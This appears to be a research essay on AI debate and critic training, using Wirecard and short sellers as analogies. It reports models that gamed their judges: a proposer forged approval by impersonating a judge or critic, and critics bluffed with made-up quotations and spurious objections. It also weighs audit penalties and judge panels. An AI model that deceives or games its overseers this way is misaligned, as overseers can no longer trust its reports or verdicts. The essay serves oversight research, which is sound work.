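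The critic in a debate is in Left's position, since its reward depends entirely on the judge's first reaction. A developer could withhold part of the reward until better evidence arrives, for instance after a disputed program has run for a month. This would slow training and help only on tasks where better evidence eventually turns up. Nobody seems to have tried it in debate training, so the case for it comes from markets.

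### Training a critic against a weaker judge

The best evidence on what an AI critic learns when rewarded for winning comes from a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, which used mathematics problems in the style of a US high-school competition. They trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, as both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

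The judge read the proposer's solution and a short critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The proposer's reward was the fraction *r* of votes in its favor, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. Both players could reason privately before writing.

The critic raised peak accuracy on held-out problems from 72.6% to 74.7%. That closed about 45% of the gap to 77.3%, the accuracy the model reached when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. These figures come from four runs with a critic, three without, and only one that rewarded correct answers directly. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but acknowledge this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

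The effect on the judge was larger. Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let TP be the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, TN the wrong answers it rejects and FP the wrong answers it accepts. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one that guesses has an MCC of about 0. In an invented example, a judge sees 100 answers, 74 of them right, and rejects 4 of the right ones and 13 of the 26 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.52. If training then teaches the proposer to get ten more wrong answers accepted, the approval rate rises from 83% to 93%, which increases the proposer's reward, but the MCC falls to 0.11. In the actual runs without a critic, reward also rose while the MCC steadily fell. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable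 for much longer.

In the transcripts, the proposer that trained without a critic began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, as if someone had already approved the solution. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the proposer didn't learn to impersonate others, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

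The critic's behavior was less encouraging. It learned to point out genuine gaps in the reasoning, which often persuaded the judge, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did.

Kenton and colleagues had tried to prevent this with instructions. One prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" that confirmed correct solutions, and another asked for the strongest case against the solution. Both critics ended up behaving the same way because both received more reward when the judge rejected the answer. The reward also overrode instructions to misbehave, at least for the proposer. When the researchers told it to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and reached similar peak accuracy.

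The critic learns honesty from this reward only to the extent that the judge can recognize it. In a further experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff by making up quotations from the proposer's solution, claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and emphasizing its claims in bold and capital letters. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy almost to the level of debates with the stronger judge and no reply, although the proposer's replies were also full of capital letters.

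### Why critics needed a word limit

In the early runs without a length limit, the critic won almost every debate because writing at length was an easier way to earn reward than finding errors. When the critic always wins, the proposer learns little from the verdicts because it loses whether its answer is right or wrong.

Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted reward in proportion to any excess. Training became stable at all three limits. At 150 words the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though the proposer's accuracy held up. The researchers now think that a critic will hack the judge by default unless the protocol restrains the players.

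The limit also hampers honest critics, who can name an arithmetic mistake in 150 words but may not be able to show why a subtle step in a long proof fails. A short objection that the judge can't follow will lose to a confident solution. The limit addresses only one known weakness of this judge, and another judge might have a different one, such as a bias toward equations or citations.

The pseudonymous authors Mitts studied and Left's headlines, which prosecutors described as sensational, also suggest that a critic will use whatever persuades its audience. A word limit on short sellers' reports would have ruled out the 89-page report on Luckin, most of which gave readers something to check. For some tasks, it might be better to limit the number of claims instead of words, so that the critic could use as much space as it needed to prove a single error.

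### Critics that learned spurious objections

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a more worrying result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the problem got worse during training.

The two teams used different models and problems. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on an easier set of mathematics problems, most of which it could already solve and assess. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped the model by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Kenton and colleagues updated all the parameters of their own model, which still had much to learn about solving and criticizing.

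The difficulty of the problems could be a large part of why the experiments differed. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 5% of debates, while any trick that fools the judge could win the other 95%. If the proposer is right 70% of the time, honest criticism can win up to 30%. Nobody has tested this conjecture by varying the difficulty alone.

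The results are also closer than they appear. Kenton and colleagues' critic hacked the judge too, until they limited how much it could write. In both experiments the proposer improved even though the critic was often dishonest, probably because a correct solution is harder to attack than a wrong one, even for a critic that attacks everything. That may be enough for a developer who wants only a better proposer and will discard the critic, but not for someone who plans to rely on the critic's objections afterwards.

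### Paying critics for true verdicts

The obvious remedy is to reward the critic when the final verdict is correct. Kenton and colleagues tried this on questions with known answers. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a fixed proposer and trained only the critic, in two separate ways.

In the first setup, the critic labeled each solution right or wrong and earned reward for a correct label. It learned to do this reasonably well on new problems, so the model could recognize errors. In the second, it earned reward only when it led the judge to the correct verdict, so it had to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones, and progress was slow.

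Kenton and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, which they haven't yet investigated. The judge may be too noisy, so that the same critique succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next, or it may be too hard to sway. If a judge would reach the same verdict in nine debates out of ten whatever the critic wrote, the critic learns nothing from those nine about which critiques are better. A reward for winning depends on the same judge, but tricks such as writing at length may work on nearly every problem, while finding a real error takes new work each time.

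A truth-based reward removes the critic's incentive to deceive, but it doesn't make the truth persuasive. A developer who has enough known answers could also skip the judge and train the model directly to label solutions. Truth-based rewards are therefore most useful where known answers are scarce, and there a developer can use them on only a small share of cases.

### An illustration: auditing a few objections

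Suppose a critic earns 1 each time the judge upholds its objection and 0 if it stays silent or loses. The developer checks a randomly chosen share *a* of the upheld objections against the correct answer. If a checked objection is false, the critic receives a penalty *P* instead of earning 1. This rule is an illustration, and none of the experiments above used it.

A critic that knows its objection is false earns 1 if it escapes the audit and loses *P* if it doesn't. On average, a successful lie earns

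(1 − *a*) − *aP*

This is negative when *P* is greater than (1 − *a*)/*a*. If the developer audits 5% of successful objections, the penalty has to exceed 0.95/0.05, or 19.

Usually a critic will be unsure. Let *q* be the chance that an objection is true, given that the judge upholds it. A true objection always earns 1, so the average payment is

*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a* − *aP*) = 1 − (1 − *q*)*a*(1 + *P*)

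With *a* = 5% and *P* = 19, the expected payoff simplifies to *q*, the chance that the objection is right. An objection with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, so the critic gains by making it. A penalty of 19 deters only objections the critic knows are false. To deter every objection that is more likely to be false than true, the penalty has to be 39.

| Share audited | Penalty that deters known lies | Penalty that deters objections below 50% | Penalty that deters objections below 80% |
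|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 199 | 499 |
| 5% | 19 | 39 | 99 |
| 10% | 9 | 19 | 49 |
| 25% | 3 | 7 | 19 |

A large penalty also deters a critic from raising correct objections it is unsure about. Suppose a critic has 100 possible objections that the judge would uphold, each with a 40% chance of being true. With a 5% audit rate and a penalty of 39, raising an objection loses the critic 0.2 on average, so the critic raises none. This prevents about 60 false objections but leaves about 40 real errors unreported.

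Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage each mistake does. Elasky and colleagues argued that accepting a bad answer does more damage in training than rejecting a good one. If it does twice as much, the critic should object whenever its chance of being right is above one third, and the penalty that sets this threshold is 29. A developer who chose 39 because "more likely than not" sounds like a reasonable threshold would lose many useful objections.

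The critic could instead state how confident it is, and the developer could grade that confidence on audited cases with the Brier score, where lower is better. A critic that believes an objection has a 40% chance of being right expects a score of 0.24 if it reports 40%, and 0.49 if it reports 90%. It can therefore raise a tentative objection without overstating its confidence, and the judge can decide whether to look into it. The audited score would still need to count for more than the reward for persuading the judge.

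Rare, heavy penalties are also hard to learn from. At a 5% audit rate, a critic that makes 20 successful false objections has a 36% chance of escaping every audit. Developers often clip or rescale extreme rewards to keep training stable, and clipping a penalty of 39 down to 5 would make lying profitable again. Auditing more cases with a smaller penalty should work better, if the developer can afford the extra audits.

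Audits can also penalize true objections by mistake. If the answer key marks 5% of true objections as false, a critic that is always right loses a tenth of its average reward at a penalty of 39. The audited tasks also have to resemble the unaudited ones closely enough that the critic can't learn to be honest only on audited tasks, but the tasks that most need debate have no answer key.

The law punishes market manipulation in a roughly similar way, with few prosecutions and heavy penalties. Left faces up to 25 years in prison on the scheme count alone. Some investors told Institutional Investor that they would wait for the appeal before deciding whether to keep funding activist short sellers, and they may well withhold money from honest short sellers. The comparison is loose, because the jury convicted Left over concealed trading intentions, whereas the audit would punish false objections.

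### Paying for changes of mind

A different scheme pays the critic for moving a prediction, much as a trader profits from a change in price. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed training two models together. For a yes-or-no question, it works like this:

1. A predictor estimates the probability that a person will answer yes at the end of the process.
2. A trader writes an argument intended to move that estimate as far as possible.
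3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new estimate.
4. They repeat this until the estimate stops changing.

The trader gets a larger reward the further it moves the estimate. The person gives a final judgment after reading all the arguments, and the predictor gets a larger reward the closer each of its estimates was to that judgment. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the trader.

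Suppose a market sells "yes" shares at price *p*, which pay $1 if the answer is yes, and "no" shares at 1 − *p*, which pay $1 if it is no. A trader who can move the probability from *p* to *p′* gains *p′*/*p* − 1 per dollar by buying "yes" shares before a rise, or (*p* − *p′*)/(1 − *p*) per dollar by buying "no" shares before a fall. If the probability starts at 50%, a trader who raises it to 80% with a misleading argument gains 60 cents per dollar. Another trader who then exposes the argument and brings the probability down to 30% gains $2.50 per dollar, because the price of "no" shares had fallen to 20 cents. A larger exaggeration makes "no" shares cheaper, so correcting it is more profitable.

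The trader in step 2 moves a price and profits immediately, as prosecutors accused Left of doing. Hubinger's protection against this is the predictor, which learns to forecast what the person will think after hearing every argument. If the predictor works, it will discount a claim that a later argument will refute, so the trader will earn nothing by lying.

The trader must also pursue reward only for its current step, because a trader that planned ahead could release its evidence in small pieces and be rewarded for each one. Hubinger proposes using the predictor, along with tools for inspecting the trader's internal reasoning, to help check for such planning.

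The target is still a person's settled opinion, and one commenter on the proposal pointed out that a person may settle on a wrong answer. The commenter also thought debate could settle harder questions than market making, because in market making the person has to take in all the relevant arguments, while in debate they follow one line of a much larger tree of arguments.

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested a simplified version in which the same language model played both predictor and trader. Each run ended after ten estimates, or sooner if the last three lay within 0.2 of each other. They compared the model's final answer with its first on five sets of questions about facts, ethics and common sense.

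Models in the Qwen family gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the question set. The GPT and Llama families gained at most 5 points and got slightly worse on one set. Two open-weight GPT models each did worse on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate.

They only prompted the models, however, without rewarding the trader for moving the estimate or the predictor for getting it right. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether those rewards encourage honesty. Some of the gain may have come simply from answering again, because they compared the results with a first attempt. The stopping rule was also loose enough that estimates of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.50 would count as settled, even though the answer had changed from no to yes. Gho and colleagues assumed that both players acted in good faith and acknowledge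 that they did not test deceptive traders.

### Keeping the two sides opposed

Penalizing the critic for false objections has a side effect: the two sides' combined reward is highest when the critic stays silent. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the two rewards always added up to 1, apart from penalties for length and format, so whatever one side lost the other gained. An audit penalty instead takes reward from the critic without giving it to the proposer.

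*AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* warns against such changes, including well-meant ones like penalizing both sides for a confusing debate. Suppose a critic with an even chance of winning notices a serious flaw that is hard to explain. If the judge understands the objection, the critic's chance of winning rises to 55%, but there is a 10% chance that the judge gets confused.

- If confusion counts as a draw worth half a win, objecting is worth 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545. The critic should object.
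- If both sides lose when the judge is confused, objecting is worth 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495. The critic should keep quiet about a serious flaw.

The developer could keep the game balanced by giving the critic's fine to the proposer. But a proposer that could gain 39 from one mistaken objection would have a strong reason to set traps, such as correct answers that look wrong. Those answers would also be harder for everyone else to read. A fine that goes to nobody seems safer, provided it is small enough that the critic still gains from raising worthwhile objections.

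The experimental evidence on strict opposition is limited and mixed. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary runs and did no better than with no critic. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, so that both could win, and debate helped in three of their five pairings. But their models were not trained in the game, so the rewards could not change how the critics behaved.

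## Keeping the judge from deferring to authority

Honest objections won't win if the judge believes whichever side seems more expert. Investors and regulators face the same temptation when a short seller contradicts a large company with clean audits. They continued to believe Wirecard, a German payments company, for years after short sellers challenged it.

### Wirecard and its critics

Wirecard belonged to the DAX 30, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. It attributed much of its reported profit to outside firms that supposedly processed card payments for it, mainly in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. Prosecutors say executives invented billions of euros of this revenue, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*.

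Warnings about Wirecard began in 2015, when the *Financial Times* started publishing articles that questioned its accounts. In February 2016 short sellers writing anonymously as Zatarra Research accused the company of fraud and money laundering. In January 2019 the newspaper reported that an executive in Singapore was suspected of using forged contracts. That October it published internal documents that listed customers of the partner firm in Dubai. Reporters had contacted those customers, and many said they had never heard of the firm, a check that anyone with the list could have repeated.

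EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, was on the other side, having approved Wirecard's accounts every year for about a decade. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, then cast suspicion on the critics. In February 2019 it banned new short positions in Wirecard for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint over suspected market manipulation that named journalists at the *Financial Times*. *The Wirecard scandal and the role of Bafin* (2022) examines both decisions. In GlobalCapital's *Reckoning begins for BaFin after it pursued Wirecard foes, not fraudsters*, the American short seller Marc Cohodes calls Wirecard "a classic example of messenger shooting".

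BaFin also responded to the accusations by asking for an examination of Wirecard's half-year accounts for 2018. In October 2019 Wirecard hired KPMG, another of the four big firms, for a special audit. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the revenue from the outside firms existed. Wirecard told investors that the audit had found no incriminating evidence. Both statements could be true, but an investor who heard only Wirecard's would have thought that KPMG had verified the revenue.

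On 22 June 2020 Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing. It filed for insolvency three days later. Moechel (2026), in *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*, puts the damage at about €24 billion.

The criminal trial of former chief executive Markus Braun opened in Munich in December 2022. After more than 300 days of hearings, the court plans to deliver its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026). In September 2026 the presiding judge said there was no sign that the business with the outside firms had existed, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung. Braun denies the charges and says that the business was real and that others diverted the profits without his knowledge. The judge said the court had found no evidence of that either. One of Braun's two co-defendants has confirmed the main accusations as a prosecution witness.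 As of 3 December, prosecutors had not yet said what sentences they wanted, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

### What the regulators did with the warnings

After the collapse, the European Commission asked the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, to find out how the German authorities had supervised Wirecard's accounts. In Germany, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a body separate from BaFin, examined company accounts first, and BaFin could step in afterwards.

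ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) found that both bodies had skilled staff and had given the case enough resources. The failures were in what they did with the warnings:

- FREP did not pick up the accusations in the international press, and between 2016 and 2018 it did not select Wirecard's accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017 for examination. BaFin did not ask it to.
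- FREP was already examining the 2014 accounts when some of the accusations appeared. ESMA concluded that it should have investigated them more thoroughly and with more professional skepticism.
- By early 2019 the press had seriously questioned whether the revenue from outside firms existed. FREP and BaFin did not extend their examination to that business until October.
- BaFin's accounting team was sometimes unaware of relevant articles, even ones that had caused a sharp fall in the share price.
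- FREP and BaFin had different ideas of what each could do about fraud. Both also thought they needed strong evidence before going to prosecutors, and they may have lacked the powers to collect it.

ESMA also found that members of BaFin's market-abuse team had traded securities related to Wirecard. That team supplied information to the people who supervised the accounts.

Deference to the company explains only part of this. It fits the lack of skepticism about the 2014 accounts well, but the article that never reached the right team was a more ordinary failure of communication, and hiding the company's name from the examiners would not have fixed it. The review also left out the decisions that look most like taking Wirecard's side. Sven Giegold, then a Green member of the European Parliament, pointed out that it did not consider the short-selling ban or the complaint against journalists,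 because it only compared the authorities' work with ESMA's guidelines on company accounts.

ESMA's reviewers tried to set aside what they had learned since the collapse, but hindsight is hard to remove. Regulators receive many accusations against companies that turn out to be honest. The fairer criticism is that the regulator had specific claims and took months to look at the part of the business they concerned.

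### When trusting an auditor is reasonable

It was reasonable for Wirecard's investors to rely on an auditor, because an auditor could ask a bank in Singapore how much money the company had there and they could not. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that EY, Wirecard's auditor, had gone more than three years without asking the bank directly, and had relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard. EY described the affair as an elaborate fraud designed to deceive investors and auditors.

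If that report is right, the investors relied on EY, which relied on documents from the company or its trustee. Each new approval looked like further confirmation but rested on the same unchecked documents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of large companies fabricate much of their revenue, and that auditors approve the accounts of 99% of honest companies and 60% of dishonest ones. An approval then lowers the chance that a company is fraudulent from 1% to about 0.6%.

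Now a critic publishes the kind of documents that turn up for 30% of dishonest companies but only 0.5% of honest ones. This raises the chance of fraud to about 27%. How does that chance change when the auditor approves the accounts again a year later?

- If a different auditor starts from scratch, with the same error rates, its approval lowers the chance to about 18%.
- If the same auditor relies on the same papers, the chance stays at about 27%, because a forgery that worked once will probably work again.

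A direct answer from the bank could settle the question. But the investor would be wrong to treat the second approval as an answer to the critic, who had argued that the approvals were unreliable.

A judge in an AI debate can make the same mistake. "All tests passed" is useful if a trusted program ran the tests and kept the log, but if only the proposer reports it, the judge still needs to check the claim. Proposers can also learn to forge approval, as one did when Kenton and colleagues trained it without a critic.

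### Detective stories and manipulative rhetoric

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), human judges read debates in which one side used rhetoric designed to exploit a known bias. The debates were about four short detective stories with known solutions. One language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had the whole story, and the researchers told them not to invent facts.

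The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four devices:

- Anchoring, which tries to fix the judge's attention on the first information given.
- Logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options.
- Jargon, meaning technical or legal language that adds no information.
- Verbosity, meaning a longer argument with an additional reason.

The researchers tested four devices on four stories. For each story, they had one plain debate and 16 debates with a device, which they applied to either the culprit's accuser or the other side, with two versions of each combination. This made 68 debates in total. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and received a small bonus for naming the culprit.

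The rhetoric shifted verdicts toward the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side was about 17 points more likely to win when it used the rhetoric than when its opponent did, and the 8.6-point shift is half that difference.

No single device had a statistically significant effect. The estimates were 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for verbosity. The experiment was too small to tell them apart. The plan was for 80 participants per device, but by a rough calculation, detecting an effect of 8.6 points four times out of five would take about 265. So we can't conclude that jargon is harmless or that it is less effective than verbosity.

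Liu and colleagues also screened the debates before showing them to people. They had six language models judge each one and kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one model toward the manipulated side and none the other way. Otherwise they rewrote it. Unscreened rhetoric might move people less, so the 8.6-point figure could be too high for ordinary debates. It could also be too low for a model trained to win, because a proposer in training would go through far more rounds of selection and would be selected for moving the actual judge.

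Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Spotting the rhetoric may have protected them. But participants were asked to identify the manipulated side after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to notice bias in the side they have just rejected.

Judges also did better when the culprit's accuser spoke first (63% right, compared with 41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but each story had a fixed order, so the comparison is between two different pairs of stories, and one pair may just have been easier.

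The explanations that 242 participants wrote are more useful to a designer. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things like motive or opportunity. Telling everyone to look at physical evidence would be easy to test, but it might not raise their accuracy to 77%, because the stories may differ in how much their physical evidence reveals.

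### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Jargon makes a debater sound like an expert, whether or not it is one. A good record gives the judge a better reason to trust a model, but deferring to that record can make poor oversight look successful, because the judge can reach correct verdicts without evaluating the arguments.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) revisits a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others in which people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. On the general-knowledge questions, conversations that led to right answers were shorter than those that led to wrong ones (4.5 human turns on average, compared with 5.6), and people did best when they didn't talk to the model at all. These findings count against the obvious explanation for the 2022 result, which was that people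 had questioned the model and caught its errors.

This fits a simple strategy of answering the questions you know and accepting the model's answers to the rest. In an invented example with 100 two-choice questions, a person knows 40 answers and guesses the other 60, scoring 70. The model scores 75, with its errors spread evenly. If the person answers the 40 and defers on the 60, the score is 40 + 0.75 × 60 = 85. This is higher than either would score alone, even though the person caught none of the model's errors on the 60 questions they didn't know.

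As questions get harder, the number of answers the person knows falls toward zero, and the pair's score falls toward the model's. The strategy therefore fails on the questions for which a developer needs oversight. In the same experiment, questions about long stories did not show this pattern, probably because people had no prior knowledge of the stories.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own test with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer, spent about 20 minutes researching online and gave a final probability. The researchers told them the model was right most of the time but not always, and it was in fact right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4 and meant to help them check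 its answer.

The guided group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, so both did about as well as someone who accepted every answer without reading it. Online research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer, and one wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

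Finding no contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one if one existed. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer, so a failed search was weak evidence. Wirecard's claim that KPMG had found nothing incriminating had the same weakness.

These participants did not see a debate. In a smaller experiment with GPT-3.5, Recchia and colleagues did show some people one argument for each answer. Those people were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone. Recchia and colleagues don't rule out that a critic with several turns might do better, but they say they know of no published test in which any oversight method helped human judges more than open consultancy with a leading model. A developer who wants to show that judges are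 checking rather than deferring should therefore compare their score with the one they would have had by always agreeing with the proposer.

### People learned from debate, but many models didn't

Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate could correct judges who started out wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers balanced the judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general subject.

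Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Judges who heard a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but judging by the percentages, the debate group probably had only about 90 people and the consultancy group about 80. With groups that small, the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be chance. The better evidence for debate is that it changed the same people's answers, mostly in the right direction.

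More confident judges were also more likely to be right. In a larger pool of judges who had read debates, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Someone using debate for a single question could accept the verdict if the judge was confident and look further into the question if not.

Results for model judges varied a lot. Some judges had no instruction about what to believe, and others had instructions to start from a true belief in half the cases and a false one in the other half.

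| Judge | Starting beliefs | Right before debate | Right after debate | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Its own | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Its own | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | Its own | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Half true, half false | 50.3% | 60.1% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Half true, half false | 52.3% | 50.8% | No |

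The three judges with their own beliefs probably knew many of the answers from training, so they could learn little from a debate and might be talked out of what they knew. The prompt gave the other two conflicting instructions, to hold a belief and to give it up if the arguments were good enough, so the results may partly reflect how a model follows instructions. The results also don't carry over easily to a judge that checks a program, where the critic can name an input and the judge can test it.

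### Panels of judges

If a judge tends to defer, a developer could ask several judges. Suppose each is right 70% of the time and they err independently. A majority of three is then right 78% of the time, and a majority of seven 87%. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of seven is right 29% of the time. If all seven are copies that make the same mistakes, the panel does no better than one judge.

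Carro and colleagues combined their human judges' answers in two ways. With equal votes, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted in proportion to each judge's stated confidence, so that one person at 95 could outvote two people at 40 and 45, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups, in which case weighted voting gave the correct answer in only two more groups than equal voting did. Voting itself therefore has better support than any particular way of weighting the votes.

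Letting people talk to each other after the debate added nothing. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Discussion can make language models less accurate as judges. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, and judges in the majority only 5% of the time. In three-judge panels that didn't have to agree, minority judges who had been right gave up their answers 25.8% of the time, while those who had been wrong corrected theirs only 17.7% of the time. The minority judges who had been right were also more confident, on average, than those who had been wrong.

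Panels that mixed models from different companies did better than panels of copies of one model. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven, while in panels of seven copies accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The judges in the mixed panels also had different demographic personas, such as ages or backgrounds, so the experiment can't show whether the mix of models or the personas helped. Panels of seven were not reliably better than panels of three.

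In Germany, an auditor, an examining body and a regulator could each have challenged Wirecard's accounts, so they too were a kind of panel. But they saw each other's conclusions, and each could assume that another had done the checking. By analogy with the model panels, a developer should collect each judge's verdict before any judge sees the others', and should not require the judges to agree.

### What to hide, what to record

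Before a debate reaches the judge, a program can remove the debaters' names and model versions, along with any reference to awards, reviewers or earlier approvals. It can also randomize who speaks first. Where the debate has two symmetrical sides, the developer can hide which answer the proposer originally gave, since Recchia and colleagues suspect that merely knowing the model's answer biases the judge. None of the experiments above compared hidden identities with visible ones, so the benefit of hiding them is plausible but untested. Hiding identities also conflicts with showing the judge a critic's record of accurate objections. One compromise is to use the record to decide which objections to check first, but hide it when the judge decides whether an objection is true.

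Hiding identities removes only the crudest signals. A confident, technical style would still come through, so the judge also needs to do some checking of its own. A protocol could require the judge to fill in a short record before it gives a verdict:

1. Which fact do the two sides disagree about?
2. What did the judge do to test it?
3. What was the result?
4. What result would have changed the verdict?

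If the second line is blank, the debate is recorded as unresolved. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar, based on checklists that researchers have proposed for courtroom judges, but they did not test it. The results from Recchia and colleagues' guided group are a reason for caution, because extra instructions for checking didn't help and may have led people to follow the list mechanically. Records can also be false. One judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiment made a table of checks that included a rule the program did not contain. If a computer can run a check, the record should come from the program that ran it.

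The developer then has to find out whether judges check answers for themselves. Elasky and colleagues counted how often judges did so, and in one pairing the rate fell from 82% to 31% when a critic took part. Another way is to show a judge the same debate twice with one difference, such as an added statement that a panel of experts has approved the proposer's answer. Without evidence, that statement should hardly ever change the verdict. With a language model as judge, this test requires only a second run of each debate. A person can judge each debate only once, so with human judges the developer would need a few hundred participants to detect an effect as large as the one Liu and colleagues found.

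For panels of human judges, the best-supported choice is a vote without discussion. For model judges, a panel of different models looks better than several copies of one model, but Carro and colleagues tested mixed panels only in discussion, not in voting. Three judges are a sensible starting point, since adding four more brought no reliable gain and each extra judge makes thousands of training debates more expensive.

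Their debaters also could not adapt to the panel. A model that trains against three judges for thousands of rounds could learn to exploit the errors all three make, and judges from different companies may share more errors than expected. The developer should therefore hold at least one judge out of training and look for arguments that the panel accepts and the held-out judge rejects.

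## Protecting critics and keeping them independent

A company that can't answer a short seller's criticism may try to stop the short seller. It can sue, make its shares harder to borrow, or ask the government to ban short selling. Similarly, a developer can weaken a critic model by training it not to raise certain objections, withholding the records it needs, or ignoring what it finds. The critic may also miss errors because it is too similar to the proposer model.

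### Companies that fought back

In February 1996 Solv-Ex, which claimed it could extract oil cheaply from tar sand, wrote to its shareholders suggesting that they ask their brokers for paper share certificates. Brokers can't lend shares that customers hold on paper, so short sellers risked having to return the shares they had borrowed. The price rose from $24.875 just before the letter to $35.375 less than three weeks later, which would have cost someone short 1,000 shares $10,500. Solv-Ex also sued a well-known short seller for spreading false information. It went bankrupt in 1997, and in 2000 a court ruled that it had defrauded investors.

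Lamont (2012), in *Go Down Fighting*, collected 327 such events at 266 companies from 1977 to 2002. Lamont searched news articles, broadcast transcripts and press releases for terms such as "short seller", "lawsuit" and "conspiracy", and sorted the results into three groups:

- 175 hostile statements, in which a company accused short sellers of lying or conspiring, or threatened legal action.
- 101 legal actions, meaning lawsuits and requests for an official investigation.
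- 51 technical actions that made shares harder to borrow, such as the Solv-Ex letter.

Over the next twelve months, the companies' shares trailed the market by an average of 2.34 percentage points a month, or roughly 25% over the year. After three years the shortfall was 42%. When Lamont compared the companies with others of similar size, valuation and recent returns, the gap in the first year was still about 1.9 points a month.

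Lamont argues that obstacles to short selling keep pessimists out of the market, so optimists set the price, which then takes months or years to fall to a realistic level. However, shares did about as badly after hostile statements as after lawsuits or technical actions, even though a statement doesn't stop anyone from selling short. Lamont notes that some of these companies probably took other actions that the press didn't report. Short interest also rose instead of falling, from about 5.5% of shares six months before an attack to 10.7% two months after, then leveled off.

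A company with something to hide has more reason to attack its critics, so the attacks may have been more a sign of overpricing than a cause of it. Lamont replies that investors should react to such a sign at once, but these shares kept falling for years.

The low returns show that investors had overvalued these companies, but not that any particular accusation was true, since an honest company can also be overvalued. Lamont writes that later events usually vindicated the short sellers, but supports this with examples rather than a count. In one example, officials from three companies testified to Congress in 1989 that short sellers had done harm. Prosecutors later charged the presidents of two of the companies with fraud, and the SEC determined that the third had made false and misleading statements.

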